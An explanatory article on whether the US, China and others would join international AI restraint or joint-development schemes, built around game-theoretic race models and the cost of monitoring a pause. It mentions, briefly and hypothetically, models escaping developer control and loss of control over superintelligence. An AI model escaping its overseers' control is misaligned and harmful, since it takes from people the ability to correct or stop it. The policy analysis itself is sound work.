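# Would governments join international schemes to develop or restrain advanced AI?

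## What governments are asked to join, and what makes a scheme feasible

International schemes for advanced AI are proposals for several governments to act together on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Some would have states slow AI development together, some would have them build AI together, and others would only require them to warn each other when something goes wrong. Nearly all assume that governments will sign and then keep their word. The United States and China, whose signatures matter most, treat AI as a contest with each other, so most of the schemes depend on whether these two would join and stay.

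The schemes are easiest to sort by what a government gives up when it joins. An incident channel requires it to share information. Washington and Beijing might agree, for instance, to tell each other within hours when a model has escaped its developer's control. Common limits require it to slow down. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines one version, in which the NATO states and China would cap the compute (the chips, data centres and power behind AI) that anyone may use to train a model. A deal of this kind, in which each state holds back development on its own territory and accepts checks, is a slowdown agreement. In a joint development project, a government gives up control because several states own or run the frontier system together. The usual example is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and manage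 jointly. In an allied partnership, the leading state shares with chosen partners what it could have kept for itself. The nearest existing case is the US-led Pax Silica, which Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes as a coalition built on supply-chain security and economic advantage rather than on common values.

Some states would give up more than others by joining these schemes. A state with no frontier models loses almost nothing by accepting a cap on them, and it mostly gains from an allied partnership. It is harder to get agreement from states that would have to give something up.

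### Who holds the power today

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. It finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Recent papers build on this estimate. Finke, for example, assumes that the seven-month gap will persist.

The lag is roughly how long a Chinese model takes to reach a level that an American one has already reached. Epoch AI measures that level by combining the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single scale. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese firm DeepSeek released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on that scale, slightly below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had scored in April of the same year.

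The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar answer by its own method. CAISI (2026) estimated an ability θ<sub>i</sub> for each model *i* and a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub> for each benchmark task *j*, with the chance of success given by σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. On this ability scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models only two months old. CAISI has a national stake in the result, but it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public. On a non-public software-engineering test, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78, while on a well-known public science test they scored 90 and 96. Since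 developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, the eight-month lag looks more credible.

Estimates from late 2026 have hardly changed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if Chinese firms could not follow American ones so closely. One way to follow them is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that limits on distillation and rented chips could widen the gap to nine months.

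Other published figures measure the gap in score rather than time, and a few points can represent the same distance as half a year. Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese models only 3 per cent behind, a record low, with 81.1 against 83.4 on one leaderboard, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) gives the scores behind that figure as 1,464 and 1,503, on a ranking in which people choose between two models' answers. Ratings of that sort have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. On cyber capabilities, which bear directly on national security, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a leading Chinese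 model of July 2026 well below the newest frontier systems.

The number matters politically because some people treat the lead as the limit on how much the United States could slow down without falling behind. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued this way, and Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* starts from his remark. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

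The imbalance in chips is much larger. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power and makes about 50 times as much. It also projects that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others, and rent more in data centres abroad, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. Smaller states have a few sources of strong leverage. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the only machines that can make the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019.

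Private companies, rather than the US or Chinese government, own most of the technology that these schemes would cover. Google and OpenAI build models, Nvidia and Taiwan's TSMC make the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the data centres. In China, the builders are Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, although Chatham House sees more state direction there. The same analysis cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026, and compares this with the €1 billion that the EU allotted to enforcing and implementing its AI Act. A government that signs a cap on training is therefore making a promise about how private firms will behave. It would currently struggle to check even the firms in its own country, because governments lack the computers, experts and legal authority to examine proprietary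 models independently.

### Participation, compliance, durability

A scheme is feasible if it meets three conditions: the states that matter join it (participation), they keep to its terms (compliance), and it survives changes in power and in government (durability).

A feature that helps a scheme pass one test often makes it harder to pass another. Intrusive inspection makes cheating harder, but it would keep China out altogether if Chatham House is right that Beijing cannot accept outside access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Exit clauses make states more willing to join, but also let them leave later. In Finke's scenario, no state can switch off another's data centres, so signatories comply mainly to protect their reputation, and a government that felt trapped could simply break the terms. Finke therefore recommends a right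 to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so a signatory that saw an outsider start to build one could leave in time to stay ahead. The commitment would be rather loose, since roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required at least that much notice. A withdrawal clause also does not settle every dispute over leaving, and the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's exit from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

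Feasibility also depends on timing. A scheme is feasible now if it could pass the tests with today's governments, rivalries and inspection tools. It is feasible after a shock if it could pass only once an event such as a grave AI accident had changed what governments fear. Chatham House expects serious rules to come about this way, if at all. A scheme that is feasible only after a shock can still be worth drafting now. People who disagree about whether a treaty is "realistic" often have different dates in mind.

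An international scheme has to serve the interests of the states it needs. No authority above governments can make them join, so an important state has no reason to take part if it judges that it would be better off staying out. Yet many arrangements that would serve everyone's interests never come about. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give one reason in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Safety benefits everyone, including states that paid nothing for it, so each state is tempted to let the others pay. They allow an exception for what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, whose members have enough resources and enough at stake to provide the good whatever anyone else does. The great powers might well do some safety work for this reason, but Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately can still push each other into racing and so lose part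 of the benefit.

### Payoffs and stable outcomes

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, lets us state the problem precisely. Suppose the leader and the follower can each either hold back or race. A payoff is a number for how good a state considers an outcome to be for itself. The table lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second. The numbers are invented and, for simplicity, symmetric between the two states.

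| | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Leader races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the follower holds back, the leader gets 3 by also holding back and 5 by racing. If the follower races, the leader gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. The leader does better by racing in both cases, and the follower can reason the same way, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome in which both race is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Both governments may sincerely prefer the top left cell, where both hold back, but a treaty that only records this preference will still fail because each does better by breaking it.

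The game changes if a state that races alone receives 2 instead of 5, perhaps because it would be left with a dangerous system and a frightened rival. It becomes a trust game, which textbooks call the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back (3 against 2), while racing remains the best reply to a rival that races (1 against 0). Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. If the leader believes that the follower will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is greater than one half. Two governments that both want restraint can therefore still race, because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back. In the prisoner's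 dilemma, more confidence would not help, since racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 3*p* whatever the value of *p*.

In a trust game, good evidence about what the other side is doing may be enough to secure cooperation. A prisoner's dilemma also needs a change in the payoffs, which a penalty can provide. If a state loses 3 for breaking a deal that its rival keeps, the 5 in the table becomes a 2 and the dilemma becomes a trust game. In Finke's scenario, most of the penalty has to come from lost reputation. That loss would matter most if states with and without advanced AI still gained from trading with each other, which Finke regards as uncertain.

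### Missing interests or missing plans

Observers disagree about what holds governments back. In March 2026 Chatham House judged binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI governance "close to impossible" in present political conditions, though it thought limited deals in narrow domains were still possible. It argued that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI companies by treaty, because it hosts many of the largest ones and can regulate them at home. China objects to the inspections that would make a treaty enforceable, and middle powers care more about access to AI than about restraint. In its view, better summits and clearer principles would not be enough to change these positions.

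In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage says he thinks the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed plan that answers natural doubts about feasibility and, above all, fits the incentives of companies and countries. When a student at the lecture asked why the idea was controversial, he replied that it could go against some parties' interests, but he later decided that this was the wrong answer. He sees several reasons to join. States would be less exposed to rivals' military AI and could spend less on matching it, poorer countries that fear being shut out would get access, and all participants would have a say in how the project ran. Companies might prefer it to heavy regulation or nationalisation.

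Brundage agrees that trust between the United States and China is very low or absent, but he argues that better design could work around this. His argument is plausible for the Chinese objection. He wants outside parties to be able to verify that a system is safe without compromising its security. If engineers can make that possible, Beijing could accept checks without handing over its model weights, and the political barrier that Chatham House treats as fixed would become partly a technical problem.

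The American objection is harder to resolve through better drafting. A country that leads in AI and sees nothing to gain from binding itself will not sign a better-worded agreement unless it also offers some benefit or removes a danger the country takes seriously. Brundage's own sketch has similar gaps. He calls military uses one of the hardest parts and has no settled answer on them, and he leaves open who may sell what the project produces. Governments would fight over those clauses, which suggests that detailed plans are scarce partly because governments' interests conflict.

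## When holding back serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when restraint would benefit even the country that leads in AI. They ask how bad losing control of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost all cognitive work) would have to be before a state that cares only about its own position would prefer to pause. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

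### Two states and four quantities

In the model, two states compete to build superintelligence first, and each chooses once whether to race or to pause. A state that races takes ordinary precautions. If it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of the system, which ruins both states. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and if it wins, nothing goes wrong. Precautions cost speed, so racing raises a state's chance of finishing first. Four quantities describe the situation:

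- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. Zero means the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is what a state loses by coming second in a contest that ends safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, uses the same scale. *C* = 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
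- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how easily the weaker state might win anyway. When σ is close to zero, the stronger state almost always wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>)

which is one half when they are level and approaches 1 as the lead grows. Let *s* be a racing state's chance of avoiding catastrophe, here 0.85. A state that races while the other pauses gains 1 − *s*, or 0.15, on the scale that measures the gap. This multiplies its odds of winning by e<sup>*B*</sup>, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. At σ = 0.1 the factor is about 4.5, so in a level contest a lone racer wins 82 per cent of the time.

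The expected payoff of state *i* against state *j* is

Pr(*i* wins) × [*s*<sub>i</sub> − (1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>)*C*] + Pr(*i* loses) × [*s*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*<sub>j</sub>)*C*]

where *s*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>j</sub> are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The first bracket is the value of winning, less the expected cost of losing control. The second is the value of coming second, less the expected cost of the rival losing control.

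Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing gives the level of *C* at which a state switches. Let *Q* be that state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, which is 1 − *P* for the leader and *P* for the follower. The state pauses

- against a rival that pauses, if *C* ≥ *W*(1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>)*Q* / (1 − *s*) − 1
- against a rival that races, if *C* ≥ *sW*(e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)*Q* / (1 − *s*) − 1.

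A state that expects to win anyway has a small *Q* and therefore low thresholds.

One of four situations results, depending on the value of *C*. If a catastrophe would do enough harm, both states pause and no other outcome is stable, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony. If it would do little enough harm, both race (Preemption). Between these two, the states may face a trust game like the one in the previous section, where both pausing and both racing are stable. In the fourth situation, Subversion, the leader pauses and only the follower races.

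A lower *W* lowers both thresholds because there is less to win by racing. More uncertainty (a higher σ) also lowers them, since a racer can no longer count on its extra speed. With two evenly matched states and *W* = 1, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the *C* needed for a mutual pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. The *C* at which one state would pause even if the other races falls from 8.9 to 2.2.

### A level contest and a wide lead

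In a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1), *Q* is 0.5 for both states when they are level. The first threshold is then 0.777 × 0.5 / 0.15 − 1, or 1.6, and the second is 0.85 × 3.48 × 0.5 / 0.15 − 1, or 8.9. When the lead is wide (Δ = 0.3, twice the ground that a lone racer gains), the leader's *Q* is 0.047 and the follower's is 0.953.

| | Level (Δ = 0) | Wide lead (Δ = 0.3) |
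|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if follower pauses | *C* above 1.6 | at any *C* |
| Leader pauses if follower races | *C* above 8.9 | at any *C* |
| Follower pauses if leader pauses | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 3.9 |
| Follower pauses if leader races | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 17.8 |

Evenly matched states face a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 1.6 and a trust game when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. A state with a wide lead pauses whatever the follower does. Pausing while the follower races cuts the leader's chance of winning from 95 to 82 per cent, but it also cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 3 per cent, and a win that ends in catastrophe is worthless. If the leader pauses, the follower can raise its own chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent by racing, so it pauses only when *C* exceeds 3.9.

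A follower that puts *C* at 3 would therefore join a mutual pause if it were level with the leader, but refuse if it were far behind. American policies that widen the lead, such as chip controls, could make a pause safer for Washington and less attractive to Beijing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the follower's temptation, though people in a stylised game are only a rough guide to governments.

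The leader's willingness to pause depends heavily on how the model defines a pause. In the formulas, one state still wins when both pause, and with a wide lead it is nearly always the leader, which gives up some speed but wins safely. Under a real moratorium, nobody would build superintelligence and the leader would keep only its present position. Suppose it values that position at 0.5, halfway between a safe win and a safe loss. A state that broke the moratorium would be the only one building and so would be sure to win, for a payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Holding back is then better only if *C* is above (0.85 − 0.5)/0.15, or about 2.3, however large the lead is. The result that a confident leader loses nothing by pausing therefore applies to an agreement to build carefully, but not to a moratorium.

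### From the precipice to the trust game

Earlier models reached different answers because they made different assumptions about how bad a disaster would be and who would suffer from it. The most pessimistic is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out in detail. In this model, each competitor has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The competitor with the highest capability minus safety wins.

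Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.9 in a winner-takes-all contest, where losing is worth 0. The follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. The leader then has to cut as well, and the undercutting stops only when the leader's safety reaches 0.2, where even a follower with no safety at all cannot overtake it. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent. This happens because disaster is also valued at 0 for everyone, so the follower risks nothing by gambling on low safety. Roussel and colleagues make restraint possible mainly by allowing disaster to be worse than defeat.

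Armstrong and his co-authors also found that competitors who know too much about each other's progress take more risks. In the example, the follower knew exactly how much safety to give up. If it had been unsure of the gap, it might have given up safety and still lost. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, builds on this by examining how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. These results concern knowledge of a rival's strength. Knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise to pause, by contrast, helps in a trust game.

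Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence: that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. They argue that both beliefs make racing more dangerous. A rival facing permanent military inferiority would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project finished. Such a sudden advantage would also require capabilities to grow extremely fast, which is when control is hardest. And whoever controlled the system could dominate politics at home as well as abroad, so an American victory might end American democracy, which racing was meant to protect.

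Their payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. In the previous section's trust game, the threshold was one half. The numbers here are only illustrative, but in Roussel and colleagues' formulas, too, states need less trust in each other when both fear a catastrophe more. With level states, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, at *C* = 3 a state needs to be about 48 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, but at *C* = 6 it needs to be only 13 per cent confident.

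Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that would race anyway. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the state does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. Their case for a trust game therefore depends on a state being able to influence its rival's behaviour.

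Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, give a simple condition for telling the two games apart. Their prize is AGI, AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first country to build it gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both pay a shared cost *c* if either has accelerated. A country that holds back while the other accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

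(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a trust game if the inequality runs the other way. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, accelerating alone gains a country 2, so any shared cost above 2 makes mutual restraint stable.

Mutual acceleration stays stable in their model however large *c* is. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm, and the other adds nothing to the danger by accelerating too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on who wins. A state that pauses while its rival races may still win and prevent the catastrophe, so a sufficiently frightened state can choose to pause alone.

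Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round, until AGI arrives. Let *k* be the chance that a round passes without it. If countries stick to one strategy, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *k*)/*k*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *M* − *F*

where *M* is what a country earns in the meantime if both hold back, and *F* is what it earns by accelerating alone. In the example above with *c* = 1, the bracket equals 1. If AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, *M* must exceed *F* by 1. If the chance is one in ten, a margin of 0.11 is enough. Restraint is therefore easier while AGI seems distant, and a belief that it is close can itself undermine cooperation.

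The requirement that *M* exceed *F* is the weak point, since a country with better models would normally earn more from them on the way to AGI. The requirement is easier to meet if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. Then, if AGI is distant enough, countries only have to earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate. But the threat works only if countries can detect each other's acceleration.

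The post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, turns the dispute into a question about one probability. Its author values a world where nobody builds superintelligence at 0. If *q* is the chance that a builder causes doom, a country that builds alone gains only while *q* is below

*V* / (*V* + *D*)

where *V* is the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a trust game above a 10 per cent risk. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. One reader objected that the people deciding may value victory far more than this suggests, for example if they hope that superintelligence would let them live almost indefinitely. If *V* and *D* are equal, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

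The formula leaves out how bad it is to lose to the other side, and the author concludes that fear of losing never turns a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but the fear still affects how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back. If winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and *q* is 20 per cent, a country that values losing at −1 should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent confident that its rival will. If it values losing at −5, it needs to be at least 71 per cent confident. A government terrified of Chinese dominance could therefore accept the whole argument for a trust game and still race.

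### Whether winning is decisive

Most of these models treat victory as a large and lasting advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge this assumption in *Against racing to AGI*. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs in two steps. (Dung also co-authored Roussel and colleagues' paper.)

| | Advocates' view of racing | With the added risks of racing | With doubts about a decisive advantage |
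|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holding back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first step makes mutual racing more harmful, but each side still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Only the second step, which lowers the value of racing while the other side holds back, affects the choice between racing and restraint, so the argument depends heavily on it.

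Some argue that holding back can serve a state's own interest because a lead in AI may not let it dominate its rivals. AI may improve through many small steps, none of which is enough to dominate a rival one step behind. A country might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and that lead would be hard to keep because competitors can copy a model through distillation or steal its weights. AI companies cannot yet keep out the most capable state hackers. A rival that saw defeat coming could also sabotage or bomb data centres. Military strength depends partly on producing large numbers of weapons such as drones, which software alone cannot do quickly. The main objection is that AI might soon speed up AI research, turning a small lead into a huge one. Those who favour holding back answer that progress this fast would also raise the risk of losing control of AI, in which case no country would hold the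 advantage.

The last column of the table still does not give a state enough reason to hold back. Racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is better if the rival races, so the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also rely on deterrence and on further benefits from cooperation. They take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race, because they think no such opponent exists.

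In Roussel and colleagues' model, doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage lowers *W*. For two evenly matched states with σ = 0.1, a mutual pause is stable at any *C* once *W* falls below about 0.39, meaning that the state that comes second would keep at least roughly three-fifths of the value of winning. American officials who expect a Chinese victory to be permanent put *W* close to 1. Persuading them that it would not be permanent could help bring about a pause as much as persuading them that AI is dangerous.

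### How far to trust the inputs

Roussel and colleagues chose the figure of 15 per cent with several results in mind, rather than taking it directly from a survey. Median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of some 2,700 researchers saw at least a one in ten chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, and in an older survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. These surveys covered AI in general, whereas the model's input is the extra danger from racing, with the danger from pausing set at zero.

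The choice matters more than their formulas suggest. The formulas use the same number for how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains, so anyone who puts the risk at 1 per cent must also assume that racing is hardly any faster. With these formulas, the *C* that level states need for a mutual pause is 1.6 at a 15 per cent risk, 2.9 at 5 per cent and 3.8 at 1 per cent. If the speed gain stays fixed and only the risk changes, *C* rises to 6.8 at 5 per cent and 38 at 1 per cent. A government that considers catastrophe very unlikely is therefore much harder to persuade than the published model implies.

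Governments also act on the danger they perceive, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that this perception is rising, citing the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and the network of safety institutes that eleven countries and the EU agreed to form in 2024. But the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title. The model also gives both states the same *C*. If one of two level states instead puts *C* at 5 and the other at 1, the second races whatever the first does. The first then races too, because 5 is below the 8.9 it would need to pause alone, so one sceptical government is enough to prevent a pause.

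Real governments have more choices than racing and pausing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose any speed from zero to the maximum and change it at any time. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the maximum speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. Starting level with safety research, the firms do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing together if the effective risk of disaster per unit of time is at least

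(1 − *g*)(α − β)

where α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. If α − β is 10 per cent a year and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, the risk has to be about 5 per cent a year.

The firms would follow a familiar pattern, in which only racing is stable at low risk, only pacing at high risk, and either one in between. The trust game therefore does not require an all-or-nothing choice. Faster safety research favours pacing, but if risk grows in proportion to the distance from safety, even research at almost the maximum speed does not rule out a race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

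Treating each state as a single actor is harder to defend. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration facing an election every four years may choose what helps it stay in office. Companies also have their own incentives. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race for AGI even when they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. A government that concludes a pause serves the country could therefore still have to impose it on firms that would otherwise keep going.

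### The case for racing anyway

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, replied that a ban would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, the AEI cited a roadmap to superintelligence from Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, backed by more than $53 billion. If China continues regardless of what the United States does, American restraint affects only which country builds superintelligence first.

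Roussel and colleagues answer that racing is the better choice only while *C* is low relative to the advantage of winning. Above the threshold, each state prefers to pause if the other does. This counters the claim that a mutual pause is always against a state's interest, but not the AEI's point about a country that pauses alone. When the states are evenly matched, pausing while the other races requires a *C* of 8.9, more than five times what a mutual pause requires. Roussel and colleagues also say that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

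*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more general argument for racing, concluding that players may race however large the catastrophe is. If a state expects to suffer the disaster whether it or its rival causes it, the loss cancels out when the state compares racing with holding back, leaving only the difference between coming first and coming second. In Roussel and colleagues' model the loss does not cancel completely, because a state that pauses against an evenly matched rival still wins 18 per cent of the time and then prevents the disaster. For a follower far behind, that chance is about 1 per cent, so the argument for racing is stronger.

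The United States is ahead, so its position is better, but the model treats pausing as a one-off choice and leaves out how long the pause lasts. Epoch AI estimates the American lead at about seven months, so the United States could halt completely for about that long before China caught up, if China kept up its present pace. The lead might last somewhat longer if Chinese firms slowed down once they had no newer American models to learn from. A longer halt would leave the two countries level. To continue it, the United States would then need either a much greater fear of catastrophe or some confidence that China had stopped too.

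## What it costs to be sure the other side complies

A government that stops frontier development at home needs to know whether its rival has stopped too, and to know early enough to respond. Inspectors and sensors cost money, and they may also reveal a state's secrets to its rival. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much monitoring a pause would need and whether both countries would pay for it. The danger is a breakout, a secret advance by a state that has agreed to hold back. The response window is the time the other state has to detect and answer a breakout before losing its position.

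### The price of deterrence

In Gan's game, a leader and a follower can each pause or advance. The payoffs are the same for both countries.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances in secret and the rival does not answer | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 2.5 |
| Contested race: both advance | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These numbers are based on the assumption that a country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and gets half the control if neither side breaks ahead. A catastrophe reduces both values to zero. Its probability is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8,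 or 3.2. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, each country pays 27*m* and then decides privately whether to pause or advance. The level *m* is the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme if one existed, so at *m* = 0.05 they would need 20 months on average to find it. If they find it within the response window, *w*, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheater faces a contested race. If they find it later, the breakout succeeds. The threat to restart is believable because the victim gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting.

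A cheater escapes detection during the window with probability e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Cheating does not pay if

3.2 × e<sup>−*mw*</sup> + 1.0 × (1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>) ≤ 2.5

which is the same as

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(breakout − race) / (cooperation − race)].

Here ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and equals ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so *w* is 12 at the start of the pause and deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month.

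Each country must also prefer the deal, after paying for monitoring, to the race it would otherwise face. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. Deterrence requires only 0.032, which costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, compared with 1.0 without a deal.

This monitoring is surprisingly light. Inspectors would need 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and they would find it within the 12-month window only 32 per cent of the time. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheater has more to lose than to gain. Its payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.0 if it is caught and rises only to 3.2 if it succeeds, so a 32 per cent chance of losing 1.5 cancels out a 68 per cent chance of gaining 0.7.

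In this example, governments can afford enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, but a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. That matters to a government whose rival may miscalculate, or may want victory more than the payoffs imply. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below β, monitoring has to produce at least ln(1/β)/*w* findings a month. For a 10 per cent chance that is 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for. Even if both countries spent on monitoring everything they gain from cooperating, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

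Monitoring does not guarantee restraint between rational rivals. Affordable monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, in which each side still does best to race if it expects the other to race.

### Why a pause runs out

Gan's follower starts only six months behind, yet it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. It advances partly through its own research and partly by copying what the leader has already done, and copying slows down as there is less left to copy. If its own research proceeds at a steady speed, the catch-up time is longer than the original lead by a factor of

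(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

where *u* is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops. If copying supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and the factor is about 2. If it supplies half, the factor is 1.4 and a six-month lead buys little more than eight months. Nobody has measured the real share. Gan infers a figure of 81 per cent from the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, which are themselves judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

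During the pause, both countries keep installing chips but their best models don't change, so an inspector comparing those models would see the same gap throughout. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed doubles with every fourfold increase in compute, so a research programme could run twice as fast with each year of the pause. A follower that starts cheating after one year has the same models as before but much more computing power, and catches up in 8.61 months. If it starts after two years, it catches up in 5.74 months.

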